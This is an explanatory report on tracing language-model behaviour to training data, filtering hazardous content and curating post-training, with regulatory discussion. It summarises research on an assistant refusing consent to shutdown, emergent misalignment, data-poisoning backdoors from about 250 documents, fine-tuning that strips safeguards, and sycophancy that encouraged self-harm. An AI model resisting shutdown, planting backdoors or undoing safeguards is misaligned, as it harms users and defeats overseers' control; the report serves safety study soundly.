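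The other difficulty is the size of the matrix. For the largest model in "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions", which has 52 billion parameters, the full matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The paper uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the matrix from much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 256 trillion numbers with tens of millions.

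Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used the method to study an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short runs of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were at most vaguely related to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. These share a theme with the reply but few words, so exact matching would probably have missed them.

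A safety engineer could learn something from that list, but it is not a trace in the sense used for code. Influence was spread over many passages instead of a handful. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the corpus. They analysed pretrained models, although the reply came from an assistant that had been trained further. They also found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases appeared in the opposite order to those in the query. They checked their approximation against the answer to the modified question, not against the result of retraining.

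### Checking the estimates against retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training set and measure the behaviour each time. They also predict each outcome by adding up the method's scores for the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes, where 1 means the method ranked the outcomes correctly and 0 means it did no better than chance.

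Retraining is a noisy test of attribution methods, because the random seed also changes the outcome. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares the variance due to the seed with the variance due to the choice of data. For a small image classifier, the seed variance was typically 3.43 times the data variance. According to the paper's formula, even a perfect method would then reach a correlation of only 1/√(1 + 3.43), or about 0.48, if researchers retrained once per subset, and 0.77 if they averaged five retrainings. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the ratio was 0.39 and the limits are 0.85 and 0.96. The paper's corrections for this noise match the usual procedure with two to five times fewer retrainings. If the seed affects a behaviour more than the choice of documents does, tracing the behaviour to documents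 explains only part of it.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the noise by measuring influence in one particular training run, with the seed and data order fixed. The method calculates the influence exactly by working backwards through every step of the run. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, by removing a random 1% of the examples used to fine-tune it (train it further after pretraining). The method scored 0.97, while two earlier methods, one of them EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. Its accuracy falls as researchers remove more of the data.

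That is close to a causal trace, but tracing each behaviour takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. The run covered only fine-tuning, so the result does not extend to the pretraining corpus. The training recipe must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight produces a well-behaved change in the result. Many standard recipes are not smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) confirms that the method's validity depends on the recipe. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for many behaviours by measuring combinations of them and estimating the individual results. The language model in its tests has 92 million parameters and was trained on simple stories.

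Estimates that need less computation now work on much larger models. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) store a compressed gradient for every training example, so engineers can later use the same store to investigate behaviours they had not thought of when they built it. For a model with 32 billion parameters, compression reduces each example's gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes, and processing an example takes about a quarter of a second on one Nvidia B200 chip.

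Heo and colleagues used fine-tuning examples. If each pretraining document took as long to process as one of those examples, the 3.1 billion documents in the corpus that OLMoTrace searches would take 100 such chips about three months and require 356 terabytes of storage. A large developer could afford that.

Checking an attribution is harder than computing it. Heo and colleagues could compare their method with retraining only on GPT-2. For larger models, they measured its agreement with EK-FAC. On GPT-2, the configurations that agreed best with EK-FAC also tended to predict the results of retraining best, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.95 for two measures of agreement. But EK-FAC is itself an approximation, and the earlier methods in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests often scored below 0.4. Those tests may understate EK-FAC's accuracy, because they concerned a single run, which is harder to predict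 than an average. Even so, agreement with EK-FAC is weak evidence that an attribution for a large model is correct.

### Repeated facts and shared causes

Attribution methods struggle when many documents state the same fact, as many pages in a web corpus do. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranked in its top N.

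When only one document stated each fact, the TRAK method had a recall of about 0.9. With 50 documents per fact, its recall fell below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Simple word matching did well throughout because the questions and documents shared invented names. This success depends on the names occurring nowhere else, and it shows only that the documents resemble the questions.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual loss. When the model is 99% sure of a token, this loss shrinks the token's gradient to 1% of what an alternative loss would give, so the few words that state the fact contribute little. Switching to the alternative loss and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. This is one of the more encouraging results of 2026, although the researchers used artificial facts and taught them in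 fine-tuning.

Adding up scores for individual examples can miss causes that act in combination, and a better loss cannot fix this. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a behaviour that appears only if the training data include group 1 or group 2, and also group 3 or group 4. If all four are present, removing any single group changes nothing, so a test that removes one group at a time would find no cause, even though removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the behaviour. An engineer who deleted the most influential page about the wrong dose could find that the chatbot still recommends that dose, because other pages give it too.

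In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether influence functions identify the documents a model learned from. They took every sentence in a corpus with a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a statement of a fact, and trained one model with those sentences and one without. Comparing the two confirmed that the model had learned the property from those sentences. The examples that influence functions ranked as most influential were relevant on average but did not always have the property, and their relevance depended on the property, the model's size and the method. The largest model was trained on 5.6 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of a modern corpus. The paper also cites earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only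 30–55% of cases.

| Method | Largest language model tested | Cost | Check on accuracy | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching (Liu and colleagues) | 32 billion parameters | 4.46 seconds per response | Relevance of the top document: 1.82 out of 3 | Presence |
| Word matching (Yu and colleagues) | 4 billion parameters | No gradients needed | High recall for facts with distinctive names | Resemblance |
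| EK-FAC (Grosse and colleagues) | 52 billion parameters | Too high to search the whole corpus | Compared with a modified question, not with retraining | Estimated influence |
| Compressed gradients (Heo and colleagues) | 32 billion parameters | 0.25 seconds and 116 kilobytes per example | Retraining on GPT-2 only, then agreement with EK-FAC | Estimated influence |
| Exact influence (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 2 billion parameters | Three to five training runs per behaviour | 0.97 correlation with retraining | Causal influence of fine-tuning data in one run |
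| Retraining on filtered text (Sindlinger and colleagues) | GPT-2 type, 5.6 billion tokens | One training run per property | Retraining is itself the standard | Causal effect of a chosen set of sentences |

### Documents whose effect a reader could not predict

Even if attribution always found the right documents, engineers would still have to recognise what was wrong with them. In several experiments, documents affected models in ways that a reviewer would not expect from reading them.

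The mildest case is PaLM, a 2022 Google language model that could translate although its developers had not deliberately included translation examples. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou et al., 2023) found over 30 million pairs of translated sentences, across at least 44 languages, in its training data. Small models trained without such text translated considerably worse, although the difference shrank as the models grew. Translated pairs are easy to recognise, but a description of the corpus by source or subject would not mention them, so a reviewer could not have predicted the ability from that description.

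A model can also learn a fact that no single training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. A model could then say that the unknown city was Paris and answer questions about it. Three distances are usually enough to locate a city, though none of them names it. This out-of-context reasoning was unreliable, particularly in smaller models. It is still a problem for a requirement such as "no document shall state this fact", because the model could learn the fact even if every document complied. Attribution would also have to divide the credit among many statements, and removing any one of them would hardly change what the model learned.

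In emergent misalignment, the effect of training examples differs even more from their content. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, which the original model did not do. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. So what the model learned depended on the situation around the code as well as the code itself.

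*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial material, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The starting model also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied between questions, and that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. A team might well require that example code in a dataset be secure, but it would trace that requirement to the hazard of insecure software, not to abusive answers about other subjects.

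In subliminal learning, a reader would find nothing wrong with the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal and had it write something unrelated, such as continuations of lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When the animal was the owl, the student named it as a favourite in about 60% of its answers, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so whether a dataset is harmless can depend on the model trained on it.

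Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added tables of numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. The paper examines models with public weights, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably. If this explanation is right, the trait's transmission depends on both the data and the training method. Only the joint version of the specification claim accounts for this, because it includes the learning configuration.

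In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted malicious documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size they tested, whereas earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the corpus.

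This undermines any requirement that caps bad documents at a percentage of the training set. If documents average 1,500 tokens, as in the corpus behind OLMoTrace, the largest training set contains about 170 million documents, so 250 poisoned ones make up 0.00014% of it. A limit of one malicious document in 100,000 would permit nearly seven times as many. An auditor who read 3,000 random documents would have about a 0.4% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Attribution could in principle find the poisoned documents after somebody saw the backdoor operate, but until then nobody would know which behaviour to trace.

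### Which links attribution restores

Attribution can partly trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Developers who have the whole corpus can list documents that may have contributed to a behaviour they have observed. For a small model, or for fine-tuning data, they can confirm these candidates by retraining. For a frontier model's pretraining corpus, confirming each candidate this way would be too expensive. Developers can also estimate how removing documents would change behaviours they have already listed, much as software engineers use traces to see what a change affects.

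The link from requirement to data is still missing, and better attribution would not provide it. The formula needs a trained model and a behaviour to measure, whereas a dataset requirement has to exist before training and state what the data should contain. Even a perfect account of why the chatbot gave the wrong dose would not tell its developers how many correct pages the next corpus needs, or on which medicines. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should help developers choose training data, but concedes that the text that has shaped a model strongly so far may not be the best for its next stage of training. The paper presents explanation as attribution's distinctive use.

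Attribution is a better tool for investigating accidents than for approving systems. Banks and Ashmore wanted investigators to be able to reconstruct the history of the training data after an accident. An open corpus with an index like OLMoTrace's and a store of compressed gradients would partly make this possible. A company that keeps its corpus private could build the same tools, but outside investigators would need access to the corpus to check the company's account.

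## How much control do filtering and curated later training give back?

Attribution starts from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, but developers can also act earlier. They can specify content that the corpus must not contain and filter it out, or write down how the finished model should behave and build its post-training data from that document. Some avoid the open web and train only on sources they have chosen. Each approach gives developers a written statement to check data against, which a web-scale corpus otherwise lacks.

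### Keeping a subject out of the corpus

Much of the research on excluding content concerns knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. Their harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge was the facts behind WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote about subjects such as virology and gene delivery.

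Running a good classifier on every document would be expensive, so the filter works in stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist. A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the stand-in subject, and it has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary from the research group behind the work. Documents with fewer than two of the terms pass. About 92% of the corpus passes at this stage, for little more than the price of a text search.
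2. A small classifier reads the other 8% and estimates the probability that each document concerns the stand-in subject. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including ordinary biology, so that it could tell the two apart. The program removes documents that score above a threshold.

The classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A cruder filter removed every document the blocklist flagged. On the final 50 billion tokens of training data, it dropped 9.36% of documents and the two-stage filter dropped 4.96%, so the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents.

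A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models without showing them the options side by side. In that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss on other subjects, common sense or reading comprehension. However, the researchers had trained the unfiltered model only until it could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model.

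Anthropic's results were weaker. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the margin above guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Other abilities did not drop significantly. The researchers give the model's size only as "medium" and did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

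The work of Chen and colleagues is more useful for what it shows about checking a filter. Some of their classifiers applied written rules about what counts as harmful, which is close to a dataset requirement. The team had no labelled documents, so it had a language model write harmful and harmless examples. On these examples, the best classifier was a large model with the rules in its prompt. But when the team used it as a second filtering stage on the real corpus, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filter. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

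### An error budget for a filter

Some invented but plausible figures show why filtering a very large corpus is hard. Suppose that one million of a corpus's 10 billion documents (0.01%) are hazardous, and that a classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Filtering would leave 10,000 hazardous documents in the corpus and discard about 100 million harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 of the removed documents would be hazardous.

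Suppose a blocklist in front of it flags 99% of hazardous documents and 10% of harmless ones, and the two stages make errors independently.

| | Classifier alone | Blocklist, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the classifier must read | 10 billion | About 1 billion |
| Harmless documents discarded | About 100 million | About 10 million |
| Hazardous documents left | 10,000 | 19,900 |

The blocklist reduces the compute the filter needs and keeps 90 million harmless documents that would otherwise be removed, but it doubles the number of hazardous documents that get through. A team has to decide which error matters more. A requirement that set a maximum number of missed hazardous documents would help with that decision, but one such as "the corpus shall contain no weapons instructions" doesn't.

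Ten thousand documents is 40 times the number that created a backdoor in the poisoning experiments. The comparison is loose, because an attacker writes poisoned documents to teach one thing, while the hazardous pages the filter misses would probably cover many subjects.

The 1% figure understates the damage from false alarms, because they would not be spread evenly across the corpus. Pages about vaccines look more like pages about pathogens than recipes do. If biology made up 2% of the corpus and nearly all the false alarms were in it, the classifier on its own would discard about half of the biology.

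The usual score for a classifier, F1, which combines recall and precision in one number, also hides the problem. The classifier in this example has an F1 score of 0.99 on a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, but about 0.02 on the corpus.

To be 95% confident that recall is at least 99%, a team would also need to test the classifier on about 300 known hazardous documents and have it catch them all. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, the team would have to read about three million random documents to find 300. Teams therefore test on synthetic documents, which misled Anthropic's team.

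### Filtering words instead of pages

A web page about growing vegetables in water may include a sentence about salmonella, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or remove both. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. In one version, the training software ignored the model's errors on medical tokens but left those tokens visible as context. In the other, it ignored the errors and replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

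The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model with placeholders, it was about 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train that model. For document filtering, it was about 1/30. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and they lost a little ability in biology but none in other sciences or the humanities. Both filters had a bigger effect on larger models.

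When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made a good filter much less effective. A team with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, which removes nearly all the medical data but also much else. Larger models can learn the other subjects from what remains, but the more aggressive filters also reduced performance across the board.

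Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds tokens about medicine, which may not be the tokens that teach a model medicine. They suggest using attribution instead to choose what to remove. In a safety argument, even a perfect check of "the corpus shall contain no medical text" would therefore only approximate a check of the requirement people care about, "the model shall not be able to do medicine."

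### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can continue its training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training better than every alternative in all but one of the tests. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

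The computing power for such an attack is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one full fine-tuning run on O'Brien and colleagues' model takes about ten hours on one Nvidia H200 chip and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, but argue that an attacker would struggle to get good data, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. This argument is reasonable for secret or scattered knowledge, but much weaker for subjects with a large published literature, such as medicine.

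In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model must train on before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. A model with about one billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens after document filtering, roughly the length of a novel, and 230,000 after token filtering. Adding an unlearning method, which tries to scramble a model's knowledge of a subject after pretraining, raised the number for document filtering to 150,000.

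Their own method uses the removed documents during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, one step makes the model worse at predicting them. This raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens, and the advantage over filtering alone grew with the size of the model. The method did little harm to the model's predictions of general text and somewhat more to its predictions of biology text. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

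These figures are far below O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, probably because the tests differ. Small models know little medicine even without a filter, so a filtered model needs to learn less to match an unfiltered one. Predicting medical text also depends partly on learning its style.

| Work | Largest model | What the filter removed | Knowledge of the removed subject | Other abilities | Later fine-tuning |
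|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to bioweapons | Chance level when options were hidden | No apparent loss | Resisted 305 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Text about weapons of mass destruction | 33.7% to 30.8% (chance: 25%) | No significant loss | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine, by token | Near chance on two medical exams | Slightly worse in biology | Took 13 times as many tokens as unlearning |
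| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine, by document, with suppression | Much worse on medical questions | Worse in biology | Lasted for 2.09 million tokens |

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that are hard for non-experts but easy for someone who has the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. This matters because many systems can now search the web and put what they find into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on a chosen subject, stopped the models from using the abstracts. No combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with an abstract in the prompt.

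O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would add little. That holds for looking up a fact, but less well for someone who can find a paper but can't understand it. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could make use of the weakness by giving trusted users a database of the sensitive material and everyone else only the filtered model.

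### Removing bad behaviour is harder than removing facts

The evidence is mixed on whether removing harmful text makes a model safer in general. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion. Casper and colleagues also cite a test in which one filter was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They add that such results are hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

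Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that toxic training text can leave a model less toxic after a later correction. They trained models with about one billion parameters on a clean corpus mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, up to a quarter of the data. Models that had seen more toxic text produced more toxic output, but the researchers then adjusted the models' internal activity during generation, pushing it away from a pattern associated with toxicity. With this correction, models that had seen a moderate amount of 4chan were less toxic than the model that had seen none. The toxic text seems to have given toxicity a more distinct internal pattern, which is easier to find and suppress. But anyone with the weights could remove the correction and have the more toxic model.

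O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits most of these results. A precise fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never sees them can't state it. Rudeness and willingness to help with a crime need no special knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

Filtering can also affect how well later training works. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model whose data was filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Developers who rely on both filtering and later training therefore have to test them together.

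### Post-training data that follow a written document

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe, in ordinary language, how each company wants its models to behave. They cover matters such as whose instructions take priority, what to refuse and how to handle uncertainty. A company can turn such a document into training data in roughly these steps:

1. People or a model write prompts on which a particular clause matters, including some where it conflicts with another clause.
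2. People write good responses, or a model drafts them with the clause in view, criticises its drafts and rewrites them.
3. A person or another model grades the responses against the clause.
4. The developers train the model to imitate the best responses, then train it further with the grades as a reward.
5. They test the model on prompts they held back, without showing it the clause.

Suppose the chatbot that recommended a wrong dose has a clause telling it to say when it is unsure of a dose and refer the user to a pharmacist. An engineer can link the hazard of an overdose to the clause, the clause to 500 training examples, and the examples to 100 separate test prompts. If the chatbot guesses at children's doses, the engineer can look for examples about children and add some if there are none. The stop-sign team got the same kind of trace from its dataset requirements.

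The pretraining corpus can't have such links, because nobody chose its pages to satisfy a clause. Post-training data are also small enough to inspect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a post-training mix with 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety. At a minute each, one person could read the safety examples in about 15 months of full-time work, while reading FineWeb at the same rate would take 375,000 years.

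There are gaps above and below this layer. Above it, many clauses in a behaviour document describe conduct but are not tied to a hazard unless the developer does a separate analysis. Below it, the pretrained model still influences how the finished model behaves, as an experiment by Tice and colleagues shows. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI systems. The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned choice and a misaligned one, such as whether to build a successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The questions cover general safety principles, not clauses from either company's document.

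| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% synthetic text about AI that behaves badly | 51% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% synthetic text about AI that behaves well | 9% |

All four models then received identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained earlier on text about well-behaved AI. A reviewer who traced every post-training example to a clause would have found no difference between the two models.

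The synthetic documents described situations like those in the questions, which partly explains the low figure. But before post-training, misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on separate questions for which the team had written no documents. A model's choice between two given options is still weak evidence of what it would do when acting on its own.

Traceability did help explain one result. Post-training made the model trained on text about well-behaved AI slightly worse on a test of deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues attributed this to the safety examples, which mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests. Someone comparing the examples with the tested behaviours could have spotted that gap before training.

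A clause in a document doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The Model Spec already told OpenAI's models not to be sycophantic when the company released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. After the release, outside evaluation found that the model was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, as Casper and colleagues recount, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Besides the clause, the developers needed a test that would find the fault before release, and such tests take many prompts. If a model passes all 50 test prompts for a clause, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

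Curated later training is also easy to undo. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A narrow set of examples can also change behaviour on unrelated subjects, as in emergent misalignment, so tracing each example to its clause doesn't account for everything the examples teach.

### Corpora built from chosen sources

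Developers who choose every source can write requirements for the whole corpus. What this costs depends on how they choose.

Using only openly licensed text limits how large a model can be. Glarou and Jaggi follow a common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, the 20 billion tokens used to train Manacá-1B are enough for a model with one billion parameters, while a 32-billion-parameter model would need 640 billion. Open licences also don't keep out unwanted subjects. Rathi and Radford took the medical papers that restored their models' missing knowledge from the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, as did Glarou and Jaggi.

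However, choosing sources for their content can make a small model better. Rathi and Radford trained on FineWeb-Edu, the FineWeb pages rated as educational, because even their largest models did poorly on the relevant tests when trained on ordinary FineWeb.

Synthetic text can follow a written requirement closely because developers can ask for exactly the documents they want. Training on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI lowered the average score on seven standard tests of ability by at most four percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try the method without restarting pretraining.

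O'Brien and colleagues had less success. They generated false documents on the subject they had filtered out, expecting that a model taught wrong facts would be harder to teach the right ones. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because it taught them the vocabulary. A fully synthetic corpus would also depend on the model that wrote it, which was probably trained on text from the web.

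A corpus from a single domain is the easiest to specify. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. The training data come from a public database that records which organism each protein belongs to, so developers can apply a requirement such as "no proteins from viruses that infect humans" with a query, without having to interpret the content. Some biological models already use such exclusions. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins.

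Maiwald and colleagues trained models of eight million to three billion parameters on data with various groups of viral proteins removed. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and barely changed their predictions for other proteins. The gap grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

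Even an exact filter had uneven effects. The team also tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Removing every protein labelled as viral from the training data made the largest model much worse on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Its performance hardly changed on the family that includes influenza, although the filter had removed the labelled proteins of both families.

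## What can assurance rest on when the pretraining data cannot be specified?

Most companies that build a product on a general-purpose model did not train the model, so they can't filter its training data and usually can't inspect it. They still have to convince customers, and often a regulator, that the product is safe enough to use. European regulators have begun to say what evidence they will accept, mostly in rules they wrote with narrower models in mind.

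### Article 10 and the intended purpose

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to choose staff and those that act as safety components in regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the training, validation and testing datasets for these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and "complete in view of the intended purpose". Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must also address where the data came from, what they assume the data measure, and which gaps could prevent compliance.

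Judging completeness against a purpose provides the reference point that a web corpus lacks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the definition of intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". This resembles an operational design domain, but it also covers what the provider says in its advertising. If a company markets a dosing assistant for children, an assessor will therefore judge its data against that wider purpose.

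The Act is less clear about products built on somebody else's model. Suppose a firm buys access to a general-purpose model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, without doing any training itself. Article 10 applies in full to systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data". On a strict reading, this includes the tool, because a trained model does the ranking. The Act defines training data as the data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, so the pretraining corpus would count. The firm would then have to show that trillions of tokens it has never seen are relevant to ranking job applicants.

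On a lenient reading, the firm developed its system without training a model, so Article 10(6) applies the data requirements only to the testing datasets. Lawmakers probably had hand-written rules in mind when they drafted that paragraph, but its wording doesn't exclude the firm's tool. On the strict reading, the firm gets little help from the phrase about doing as much as possible, because it applies to errors and completeness but not to relevance or representativeness.

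If the firm fine-tunes the model on past applications, that is clearly training, so Article 10 applies at least to those data. The Act also allows a combination of datasets to meet the criteria, so the firm might argue that well-chosen fine-tuning data make up for an unknown pretraining corpus. The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues weakens that argument, because large differences between models persisted through identical later training.

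Standard Intelligence says in a compliance guide that nobody can satisfy Article 10 for a general-purpose model's pretraining data. It recommends that the firm build its own evaluation dataset and test the model's behaviour on it. A vendor's guide has no legal weight, but the advice is sensible under either reading, because the testing data are the only data the firm fully controls.

Firms have some time to find out which reading will prevail. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the one that ranks applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Many of the technical standards that should explain the details are still in development.

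Article 10 will not apply directly to every product in this second group. The Act leaves sector regulators to build its requirements into their own rules for a list of products that includes aircraft and road vehicles, so Article 10 would not apply directly to the stop-sign detector. For other products, including medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide where existing product law protects people well enough that the Act's requirements can be limited.

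### Aviation and medicine

EASA published its first proposal for such rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) and leaves generative models for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* still described the second proposal as forthcoming, and EASA had not yet answered the comments on the first.

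The industry standard, ED-324, is also still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target date of 31 December 2026, and SAE International will publish the same standard as ARP6983. Supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning, should follow by mid-2027. The page lists no document on generative models.

EASA has gone further in its non-binding guidance. In June 2026 it released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason over explicit facts and rules) and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, reports that large language models are also in scope. According to the essay, applicants could use off-the-shelf models only under strict limits on how critical the function is, and only after carefully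 evaluating the model's performance.

The essay also reports that EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer shows that the system produced an output under the declared conditions instead of tracing the output to a rule. This is a weak substitute, because a component can make mistakes well inside its domain, as when a detector triggers braking for an advertising board. The declared domain determines where test evidence applies, but the evidence has to come from tests.

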